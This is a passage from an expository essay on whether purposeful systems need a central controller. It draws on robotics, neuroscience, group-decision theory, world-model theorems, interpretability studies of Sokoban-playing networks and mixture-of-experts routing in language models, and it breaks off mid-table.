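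The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the 1991 paper "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?". He accepted that a surprising amount of activity needs no concepts if the creature's senses pick up the features that matter for its task, but he argued that there is a limit to what such a creature can do. Even Herbert's reflex could not distinguish an empty can from one that somebody was still drinking from. Herbert worked because each step left a trace that the next step could detect, such as a can between its fingers and then a weight in its hand. The Lisbon trip offers few such cues. The traveller has to buy a ticket on Friday because of a meeting next Tuesday in a city she can't see, and nothing in her office will look different if she forgets.

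A recent argument described in Neuroscience News has the same difficulty. Tom James, a psychologist, objects that standard models of decision-making put a miniature person in the brain, whose own decisions then need explaining in the same way, and so on without end. He points to a robot that has only basic sensory and motor modules but follows walls, apparently on purpose. The robot shows that behaviour can look chosen without an inner chooser. But the wall stays within range of the robot's sensors for as long as the robot needs it, so the example is weak evidence about decisions that depend on absent things.

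Brooks's layers are also limited because, as Redgrave and colleagues point out, the designer fixes their order of priority, and a lower layer can't interrupt a higher one the way a higher one can interrupt a lower one. A fixed order works for a robot with a few goals. With dozens of goals, a good order is hard to find and often doesn't exist, because what should come first depends on the circumstances.

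### A central selector that understands nothing

A system can set priorities more flexibly without a planner by having its behaviours compete. Each behaviour inhibits all the others in proportion to its own strength. A behaviour with a slight lead suppresses its rivals a little more than they suppress it. This weakens their resistance and increases its lead until it wins outright, so the animal settles on what to do without any one component making the decision.

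Linking competitors directly to each other takes a lot of wiring. With *n* competitors, each needs a link to the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links in total. A central switch needs one link from each competitor and one link back, or 2*n*. For 100 competitors, that is 9,900 links compared with 200. Adding one more competitor takes another 200 links in the first design and two in the second. The switch saves links only when there are at least four competitors; with three, both designs need six. Redgrave and colleagues take this comparison from earlier work by McFarland and by Snaith and Holland. They also argue from modularity that if a separate device does the selecting, evolution or an engineer can change how an animal feeds without accidentally changing when it flees.

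Their candidate for this switch is the basal ganglia, whose output normally inhibits the systems that produce movement. When one candidate action has the strongest support, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that action and keep inhibiting the rest. When experimenters removed this inhibition from a region of the rat brain that turns the animal towards things it senses, the rats seemed unable to resist turning to anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could.

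A useful switch also has to avoid going back and forth over small differences. Suppose the travel system gives a strength of 0.60 to keeping the Wednesday ticket and 0.61 to rebooking. It rebooks, but then a fare rises slightly, the order reverses, and it tries to cancel the new booking. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the winning action increases its own support through feedback. If the current choice got a bonus of 0.05, small changes in fares would no longer reverse it, but the host's news still could. A mechanism this simple may explain some of what looks like firmness of purpose.

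This kind of selector seems to be very old. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, conclude that vertebrates have conserved its structure and function for some 560 million years. Prescott, Gurney and colleagues (2002), in *The Robot Basal Ganglia*, tested whether the circuit could work as a selector by putting a model of it into a robot.

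The wiring count is a reason to have a hub, but not a reason for the hub to understand anything. It also favours a shared itinerary, which each part needs only to read and write. The strengths that the switch compares have to come from other parts, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest that information about context and the success of earlier actions helps to adjust them.

Redgrave and colleagues also point out that a single switch isn't enough. An animal can move its legs and its head independently, so the brain needs separate competitions for each. The winning movements may be physically compatible but still make a foolish combination, like walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that at least one higher level of selection has to choose between combinations. In their scheme, the top level selects a general course of action, such as "escape", and only movements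 that serve it can then compete further down. This goes some way towards a central controller, since one level constrains all the others. But the top level could itself work by comparing strengths, and they suggest that copies of one standard circuit could do the selecting at every level.

### Distributed control in the brain

Psychologists have also tried to explain control without a central executive. Eisenreich and colleagues argue that control in the brain may emerge from simple rules for how large numbers of components interact, with each component doing the work and helping control it. Because such systems are unfamiliar, their paper begins with the example of animals that live in groups, especially social insects.

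A honeybee swarm looking for a new home shows how this can work. According to the biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues, scouts inspect hollow trees and return to dance for the sites they found. A scout dances longer for a better site, so better sites attract more visitors, who dance in turn. Scouts also butt bees dancing for rival sites, which makes those bees stop sooner. Once about twenty or thirty scouts are at one site together, they start preparing the swarm to fly there. The swarm as a whole compares the sites, even though few scouts have seen more than one and the queen takes no part.

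The bees' scouts all assess the same thing, how good a tree is, so their assessments can be added together. This is like the running total of travel costs, but on a larger scale. Insects show that a group can weigh options without an overseer, but not how it would handle an unexpected kind of consideration.

Evidence from brains is suggestive but doesn't yet settle whether a purposeful system needs a central controller. Zink and colleagues propose that executive functions emerge from highly distributed processes, with no central executive. Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, studied rats without that region, which researchers often treat as a seat of control. If control survives the loss of a region, it can't depend on that region alone, but a controller might sit elsewhere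 or the remaining tissue might take over. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, describe a circuit for flexible task control in macaques that is both distributed and specialised, so a single controller and an undifferentiated network aren't the only options. Zhou and colleagues say that most researchers still place controllers in particular regions, and they trace how metaphors of power have shaped the definition of control.

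### The discursive dilemma

In *Self-Organization of the Embodied Mind*, Huang (2017) calls his theory of the mind's organisation "neuro-democracy". If control is anything like voting, it inherits the discursive dilemma, a problem that political theorists and legal scholars found in committees and courts.

Suppose three modules control a driverless delivery van. Each uses somewhat different data to determine whether the route is open, whether there is enough fuel, and whether to go. Under the rule all three share, the van should go if the route is open and there is enough fuel, and otherwise stay. The van uses the majority answer to each question.

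| | The route is open | There is fuel | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every module is consistent, but the van accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. As a result, it stays where it is without any reason that could guide its next step. It won't refuel, because it accepts that there is fuel, and it won't look for another road, because it accepts that the route is open.

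The problem isn't especially rare. If each of the three modules judges each premise at random, with even odds, there are 64 possible combinations of judgments, and six of these (about 9 per cent) give the result in the table. Adding modules raises the proportion of inconsistent results towards 25 per cent. With a very large number of modules, both premises will win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the modules will accept both at once, so the majority will almost always vote to stay. Real modules do better than chance and tend to agree, which makes the dilemma less common but doesn't remove it.

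Christian List and Philip Pettit, who work on the philosophy of group decisions, proved in 2002 that no way of combining members' judgments avoids this problem completely. If a procedure must accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, treat the members equally, and treat every proposition in the same way, it can't guarantee collective verdicts that cover every proposition and are consistent with one another.

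List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) argues that a group can still be an agent in its own right if it stops treating every proposition alike. The simplest method is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion. For example, a van controlled by three modules accepts that the route is open and that there is fuel, so it goes, even though two of the modules are against going. The van's decision depends on its modules' views about the route and the fuel, and can't be predicted from their views on going alone. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the group's attitudes as its own rather than as shorthand for what most members think.

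The system needs no overseer, because a simple device can count the votes on two premises and pass on "go" if both succeed, without understanding either premise. However, a consistent decision can still be wrong. Suppose each module judges each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right about a given premise 89.6 per cent of the time. When the route is open and there is enough fuel, voting on the premises sends the van off in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for voting directly on whether to go. But when the route is open and the tank is too low, voting on the premises wrongly sends the van off in about 9 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for the direct vote. If a breakdown costs much more than a late parcel, the designer might reasonably prefer the direct vote and find another way to give the van the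 reason for staying put.

### What a distributed system has to add

The van's modules vote at a single moment, but an agent also has to keep its decisions consistent over time. Suppose the travel system approves a hotel on Monday, a flight on Tuesday and a train on Wednesday, each by a sensible vote on what looks affordable that day. Together they may cost more than 600 euros. To prevent this, the system needs a record of earlier decisions that constrains later ones. Pettit makes the same point about committees, which often run into the dilemma because last year's decisions serve as premises for this year's. A record is a shared medium, so a system with no planner now has something like the common itinerary. It also needs a way to withdraw earlier decisions, or one bad booking will permanently constrain later ones.

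New considerations are harder to handle. If the customer cancels the parcel, the van's modules can vote perfectly on the route and the fuel, and the van will still deliver something nobody wants, because the cancellation isn't on the agenda. One procedure that List and Pettit discuss comes closer to handling this. The members take a provisional vote on each issue, check the result against what the group has already accepted, and reconsider when the two conflict, revising an old commitment if necessary. In a committee, any member can also raise something that nobody had planned to discuss.

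So the modules would need a way to share a new item with all the others, and enough understanding among them to see what it affects. A simple program can find a contradiction between two recorded judgments, but choosing which to give up requires some idea of what they are for. Committees manage this partly because each member is a person who can follow the whole discussion, so they are poor evidence that narrow modules could do the same. The travel system might get by if the calendar module could recognise that a video call makes travel unnecessary and the flight module that a ticket is now useless, even if neither followed the entire trip. The system would then have no central controller, but its modules would be much less narrow than the ones that left the traveller with a flight on the wrong day.

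## Must a skilled agent model the whole, and where is that model found?

To cope with a surprise like the video call, modules need some knowledge of what follows from what. A proof that every skilled agent must have a great deal of this knowledge would seem to strengthen the case for a central controller, because the obvious place for a model of the whole is a part that can consult it.

Researchers call this kind of picture a world model, though they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators as examples. Here it means an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of actions. The travel system has a world model if it can work out, before buying anything, that a Monday flight will get the traveller to a Tuesday meeting and a Wednesday flight won't.

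### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) was an early attempt to prove that control requires making a model. The paper came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby thought neurophysiologists could also learn from the result what the brain must do to keep the organism alive.

In their set-up, events happen in a system with fixed probabilities, a regulator responds to each one, and the event and the response together determine the outcome. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible.

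The proof begins with a regulator that sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, where the two lead to different outcomes. This regulator could lower the entropy by favouring whichever response leads to the more common outcome, so it isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each event, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping from events to responses as a model of the system.

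That is a very weak sense of "model", because the fixed response can be the same for every event. Suppose the travel system always buys an open ticket valid on any day. The traveller arrives on time whenever the meeting is, so the outcome never varies and the regulator is optimal, but the rule contains no information about the meeting's date. The paper's abstract describes an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one match, but the theorem establishes only a mapping that can send every event to a single response. Entropy is also a poor measure of whether a system achieves its purpose, since a system that made the traveller miss every meeting would have equally steady outcomes.

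### The world-model theorem

An open ticket works because the system has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, who make the same complaint about constant responses, ask instead what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. They make these assumptions:

- **The environment** has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.
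- **The agent** is a policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The same history and goal always produce the same action.
- **A goal** is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- **The failure rate**, δ, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent on any goal up to that depth. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

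The theorem concerns *p*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who has the agent's policy can calculate an estimate *p̂* whose error is limited by

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *p* is one half, a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51 determines the probability to within 0.1. At depth 5,001, the error is at most 0.01. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs a depth of 501 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it meets the condition for long enough goals. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*.

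The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the traveller's route involves a tight connection in Madrid that works 70 per cent of the time, and an experimenter wants to extract this figure from the agent. She sets it the goal of flying the route ten times and making the connection either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives, and it can't influence whether the connections work.

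When *k* is small, the agent should bet on "more than *k*". The probability of more than six successes is about 65 per cent, so "more" is still the better bet at *k* = 6. At *k* = 7, "at most seven" is the better bet, with a probability of about 62 per cent. A perfect agent switches at seven, and the experimenter infers a probability of about 0.7 without asking the agent for one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at six, seven or eight. More flights would narrow the range.

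The method can miss rare events. If something happens on fewer than about one flight in fifteen, it will probably not happen in ten flights, so a perfect agent bets on "at most zero" straight away and the experimenter's estimate is zero. A skilled agent may therefore have no usable information about strikes. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of states, all visible to the agent. A host who turns the meeting into a video call causes trouble for the travel system because nobody listed that state. The theorem therefore leaves out the unforeseen events of ordinary life, which made the integration requirement plausible.

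Agents that look only one step ahead don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a perfect one-step agent puts no useful limit on the probability of any outcome of its actions. An agent choosing the airline more likely to arrive on time makes the same choice whether the two airlines' chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10, because it only needs to rank them.

They also tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and to less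 general agents than the original proof required.

### Why the theorem doesn't locate the model in a part

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought intelligent behaviour did not require a model of the world. The theorem does not apply to his can-collecting robot, because nobody could give it a new goal, but it would apply to a robot that could carry out any long sequence of instructions. Richens and colleagues seem to be right about this, at least for environments that meet their assumptions.

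The theorem doesn't show that one part of the agent holds the model. A policy describes only the inputs and outputs of the entire agent, and as Fodor pointed out, these don't reveal how many mechanisms connect them. If a travel system with a planner and one with only a shared itinerary made the same choices, the experimenter would recover the same probabilities from both. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

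An extreme case is a huge table with one row for every combination of history and goal, where each row contains only an action. If the actions are good enough, the theorem applies, and the experimenter can recover the 70 per cent chance of making the connection, even though no row contains that number or represents the trip.

No real system has enough memory for such a table, so real agents have to work out their choices from something more compact. That may well be a world model in the ordinary sense, which is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't establish it. A compact model could also still be spread across many parts of the system.

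### How local steps can produce a global plan

A corridor of five cells, with the goal in cell 5, shows how a plan for the whole can arise from parts that interact only with their neighbours. Cell 5 always has the distance 0. The other four cells start without a distance, and each repeatedly sets its distance to one more than the smallest distance among its neighbours.

| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
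|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ? | ? | ? | ? | 0 |
| 1 | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | ? | ? | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | ? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After four rounds, cell 1 has the right distance, although no cell has access to the whole corridor. A robot in any cell can reach the goal by always moving to a neighbour with a smaller number. In a building with many branching corridors, the same rule would find the shortest route from every room. The five numbers together form a map of the way to the goal, but each cell holds only one of them.

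The method is slow, because information moves one cell per round, and it can fail badly when a route closes. If someone closes a door between cells 2 and 3, cells 1 and 2 can get distances only from each other. Cell 2 reads cell 1's distance of 4 and changes its own to 5, cell 1 then changes to 6, cell 2 to 7, and the distances rise without limit. Neither cell can detect that the other's distance depended on a route that no longer exists. Early internet routers had the same fault, and one of their standard protocols deals with it by treating a distance of 16 as unreachable.

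### What researchers found in networks that play Sokoban

We already know how the corridor works because its designer wrote the rule. A trained network is a better test, since training could have produced a central planner, a distributed process or a collection of tricks. Researchers have studied this question most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

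In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network has three layers, each with a memory made up of 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square of the board. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers in a small patch around it, using the same weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

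It solved 99 per cent of test puzzles, and it solved more of the difficult ones when the experimenters gave it extra time before its first move. A version whose memory had no grid layout solved 74 per cent. A network with a built-in calculation much like the corridor's solved only 56 per cent, probably because boxes can block each other, so knowing the distance to a target isn't enough.

Playing well and improving with extra time suggest that an agent plans, but don't prove it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside the network. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, a probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes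 that read the board directly, so their accuracy didn't come only from computing the solution from the board. The numbers for a single square were nearly as informative as the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, which suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

The researchers drew all the predictions on the board and found that they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and became more accurate when the network had more time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found that extra computing time helped a similar network avoid short-sighted moves that make a puzzle unsolvable.

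To test whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan in its memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then marked squares on the short route "never" and made the first square of the long route point along that route. When they edited the player's route, the player took the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in most tests, with large variation between runs. The stored plan therefore influences behaviour, although the evidence is weaker for boxes than for the player.

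Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. In their copy of the network, they could read the plan directly from particular channels. For example, a high number on a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58 per cent. It fell by 11 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

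The plan grows much as the distances do in the corridor. One kernel raises the number on the next square in the direction of a push, and another works backwards from the target. The kernels therefore encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model, although the researchers didn't give the network one in training. When two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

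Unlike the corridor, the network can also abandon a route. A wall produces a negative number, which travels back along the route and erases it until another route can take over. When the researchers made these numbers positive, the neighbouring part of a long-range plan survived in 85 per cent of cases.

In another experiment, they started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It normally chooses short routes because they connect first, so it can make a sensible choice without any part that compares lengths.

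The plan also weakens with distance, as expected if it passes from square to square. The network was trained on 10-by-10 boards and fails on some much larger ones because the numbers representing the plan become too small. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve one such puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

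### What the global step does

One operation in the network does reach the whole board at once. After each layer's calculation, the network takes the average and maximum of every channel and sends a combination of these to all squares. Guez and colleagues added this pooling step so that information could travel faster than one small patch at a time, but found that it improved performance only marginally.

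Taufeeque and colleagues found that pooling, a natural place to look for a central controller in the network, carries much less than the whole plan. One set of channels marks the next move on the square where the player stands, and pooling copies that move to every square, where the network's final stage reads it. When the researchers changed the copied move, the player made the researchers' chosen move 99.7 per cent of the time. Control over the next action is therefore highly centralised, but the routes that justify it remain spread over the board. The copied signal can specify a move to the left without representing the box that the player is going to fetch.

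The network thus largely meets the integration requirement, since a wall far from a box can change the player's first move, and it does so without any single part that models the whole puzzle. This result calls for caution because the design forces most calculations to be local, so training was never a free selection between a local method and a central one. The researchers also can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. The timing of that switch depends on the whole puzzle more than any single route does, and it could involve a mechanism they haven't found.

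The last difficulty is deciding what counts as a part. If engineers installed this network in a warehouse robot, alongside a camera and motors, it would be the robot's central controller. The Sokoban results provide a trained example of a planner made of simple parts, which is the possibility used to answer Ryle's regress, but they don't show that such a robot could work without a central controller.

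### Could one search process serve every goal?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have proposed a more centralised picture. They suggest that a capable network may contain one general search process, which takes a goal as input and looks for actions that achieve it. If so, an engineer with good enough tools could find where the network represents its goal and put a different goal there. The network would then use all its skill for the new goal.

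Sceptics reply that search takes a lot of computation and that training rewards shortcuts. No machine can examine every possible plan, so its skill depends mostly on which few it considers, and methods that find good plans for one goal may be useless for another. A chess program, for example, has a fast search and a lot of stored knowledge about which positions win. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but much of that knowledge would not help.

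To support the hypothesis, researchers would need to find a goal representation that they can change separately from the plan. After the change, the network should pursue the new goal competently over many steps, including when it never pursued that goal in training. The same internal process should produce the behaviour each time. The evidence would be weaker if the network changed only its next move, or if researchers had to rewrite the route as well as the goal.

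In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a maze-solving network in an early attempt to understand and control a trained agent from the inside. Taufeeque and colleagues place that study among those that identify what a network represents without working out the algorithm it has learned. Their own results on a Sokoban network come closer to testing whether an agent has a general procedure. The network uses the same kernels for every box and every target, so it does have one of a limited kind. They go further and call the network a learned optimiser, with an internal measure of value that they say differs slightly from its training reward because it does not directly account for the number of steps. Researchers have also reported signs of looking ahead in chess networks and in language models that write poetry.

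Bush and colleagues' edits changed the route but not the goal, since the boxes still ended up on their targets. A more direct experiment would be to make the network represent a target on an ordinary square, leave the rest of its memory alone, and check whether it builds a new route and moves a box there.

Even a clear success would not show that one part models the whole, because the corridor can be redirected too. If the goal moves from cell 5 to cell 1, cell 1 holds the 0, cell 5 follows the ordinary rule, and after three rounds the distances are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. This small change redirects the whole system, although the cell that changed has no information about the other end of the corridor.

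Removing the search process wouldn't show where the model is either. The Sokoban network would probably stop planning on every board without the kernels that extend routes, but those kernels' weights contain nothing about where the boxes are in any particular puzzle.

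## Does anything in a mixture of experts grasp the whole?

Researchers had to work out how the Sokoban network divided its work, whereas in a mixture of experts the division is part of the design. Many large language models now have this structure. The router, which chooses the experts for each input, can look like a manager of specialists, which might suggest that even engineers who wanted a modular system had to put something in charge.

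### How a router chooses experts

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture of experts has many such networks side by side and runs only a few of them for each token, so developers can add a lot of stored knowledge with little extra computation. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a typical version. Once attention has added information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, giving *h*, the layer does the following:

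1. The router multiplies *h* by a learned matrix that has one row, *wᵢ*, for each expert. This gives each expert a score, *sᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *h*, which tends to be high when *h* points in a similar direction to that expert's row.
2. The router keeps the *k* highest scores and drops the rest.
3. It converts the scores it kept into weights that add up to one: *gᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σ exp(*sⱼ*), where the sum covers only the chosen experts.
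4. Each chosen expert processes *h*, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*h*), to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The router picks the first two. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, their weights are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert's output would raise some number in the vector by 10 and the second's would lower it by 10, the layer raises it by about 4.6. The other two experts don't run, so they add nothing to the result. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes a common variant that converts all four scores into weights before choosing, which gives the same two experts weights of about 0.64 and 0.24.

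Each routing decision covers one token in one layer. A model with 32 such layers makes 32,000 decisions for a text of 1,000 tokens, and no higher-level router checks that they fit together. The decisions still affect one another, because what the experts in one layer add to the token's vector changes the routing scores in the next.

Without some correction, training tends to favour a few experts. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on gets more practice, improves, and so attracts more tokens. Many developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use, which they call load balancing. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified form of it:

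penalty = Σ (*p̄ᵢ* − 1/*E*)²

Here *E* is the number of experts and *p̄ᵢ* is the average weight that the router gives expert *i* across a batch of tokens, before it drops any. The penalty is about 0.23 if four experts average 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and zero if each averages 0.25.

The load-balancing penalty does not depend on whether an expert suits a token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that it also trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, since a shared feature pushes them all towards the same experts. If a whole batch came from one conversation about a trip to Lisbon, Lisbon would be a shared feature. They suggest that this may be why models balanced over small batches fail to develop experts for particular topics. Their proof makes simplifying assumptions, but they found the predicted pattern in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty,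 and not in a model trained without one. To that extent, load balancing makes the router less likely to represent the overall situation.

### The single gate of 1991

The original design was more centralised. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) used a single gating network that normally received the same complete input as the experts and chose one of them to produce the entire answer. They trained it to tell four vowels apart using data from 75 speakers. Each input was two numbers, the main resonant frequencies of the sound, and each expert could only separate groups of points with a straight line. The mixtures were as accurate as ordinary networks, at 90 per cent on new speakers, and needed about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, the gating network ended up using essentially only two or three of the experts.

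The gate in this system received the whole situation, but only because the situation consisted of two numbers. It was still not a central controller, since it represented no goal and sent the experts no instructions. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, by Nowlan and Hinton, found that how such a system divides a task depends strongly on the kind of input the gate gets. *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, by Jordan and Jacobs (1991), described a version that splits the possible inputs into regions and then subdivides them. Such a hierarchy would come closer to central direction than the routers in a language model, each of which gets a single vector from a single layer.

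### How context reaches a router

A router works on one token at a time, but its choice can reflect other parts of the text because attention has already added information from them to the token's vector.

Suppose vectors contain only two numbers, one for money and one for landscape. The word "bank" starts as (1, 1), because on its own it could mean either. In a sentence about a river bank, the vector for "river" is (0, 2), and attention adds half of it to "bank", which becomes (1, 2). The router's row is (1, 0) for a finance expert and (0, 1) for a landscape expert, so their scores are 1 and 2, and the token goes to the landscape expert. In a sentence about a bank loan, attention adds half of the vector for "loan", (2, 0), so "bank" becomes (2, 1) and goes to the finance expert. The router applies the same rule both times, without direct access to "river" or "loan". In the same way, an early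 sentence that turns the Lisbon meeting into a video call could change which experts process the word "flight" several hundred tokens later.

Real models behave somewhat like this. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts for it in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, used with either the same meaning or different ones. They counted the experts the two uses had in common and corrected for chance. DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models all shared more experts when the meaning was the same. The difference was largest in DeepSeek-R1, but Olson and colleagues note that this might be only because it has 256 experts per layer, while Mixtral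 has 8.

*On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky and Oseledets, 2025) presents evidence that routers use a token's position in the text, not only its meaning.

### What the experts specialise in

Early studies found little evidence that each expert handles a subject such as law or biology, despite the name. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported that philosophy papers and biology abstracts used the experts in almost the same proportions, while the indentation in computer code always went to the same experts. *OLMoE* (2024) found that after 40 per cent of training, up to about 80 per cent of the router's choices already matched its final ones.

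Models can divide work by subject if developers encourage it. *ReMoE* (2024) replaced the usual top-*k* choice with a smoother rule, and one expert received more than half the tokens from scientific papers, code and a technical question-and-answer site. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training left tasks and experts poorly matched, with or without load balancing. Adding a training objective matched them clearly, but accuracy stayed about the same. A clear division by task therefore seems possible but not necessary for good performance, at least on the tasks in that experiment.

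Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular words, and think earlier researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of speciality. For hundreds of experts in three models, they collected the passages on which each expert had its largest effects and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. A second language model then used the description to pick out that expert's passages from those of other experts, and usually did well. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3 completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. However, the descriptions are based only on the passages where each expert has the most effect, so they may not fit the more ordinary tokens it processes.

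Interventions give some evidence that experts have distinct jobs. Ternovtsii (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a model with very simple experts and pushed its vectors towards one associated with time. This raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321 per cent across 44 prompts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) tested larger models by switching off the experts linked to a given question. The models could often still answer the question, but they failed much more often than when random experts were switched off.

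### Experts that are active everywhere

Other results look more like evidence of a core that directs the rest. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice exam into nine domains and measured how much weight three models' routers gave each expert. In the layers they list, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 per cent of the weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues call such a group a standing committee and suggest that it coordinates logic and grammar while other experts supply subject knowledge.

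There is little evidence that the committees coordinate other experts. They handle words such as "the" and "which" in many subjects, but processing common words is very different from coordination. Each layer also has its own committee, made up of different networks. The main analysis recorded routing at the last token of each question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated texts can activate nearly the same experts in deep layers while a model processes a prompt, but that the selections diverge once it starts generating text. They suggest that committees reflect information that most texts share, such as syntax.

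*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict the committee result. It reports that any two experts work on the same token only about 0.02 per cent of the time and concludes that the router chooses them largely independently. If that figure is an average over all pairs, it is not evidence against committees. A token that activates 4 of 256 experts activates 6 of the 32,640 possible pairs, so the average must be about 0.02 per cent, even if the same four experts handle every token.

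Removing an expert is a better test of its importance. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed what they call super experts, the few experts that produce extremely large numbers. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts in one layer at one token and measured how much the model's probability for the correct next token fell.

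| Experts removed | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 super experts out of 6,144 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Score on school maths problems falls from 89.6 to 42.4 |
| Randomly chosen experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same score barely changes, at 89.8 |
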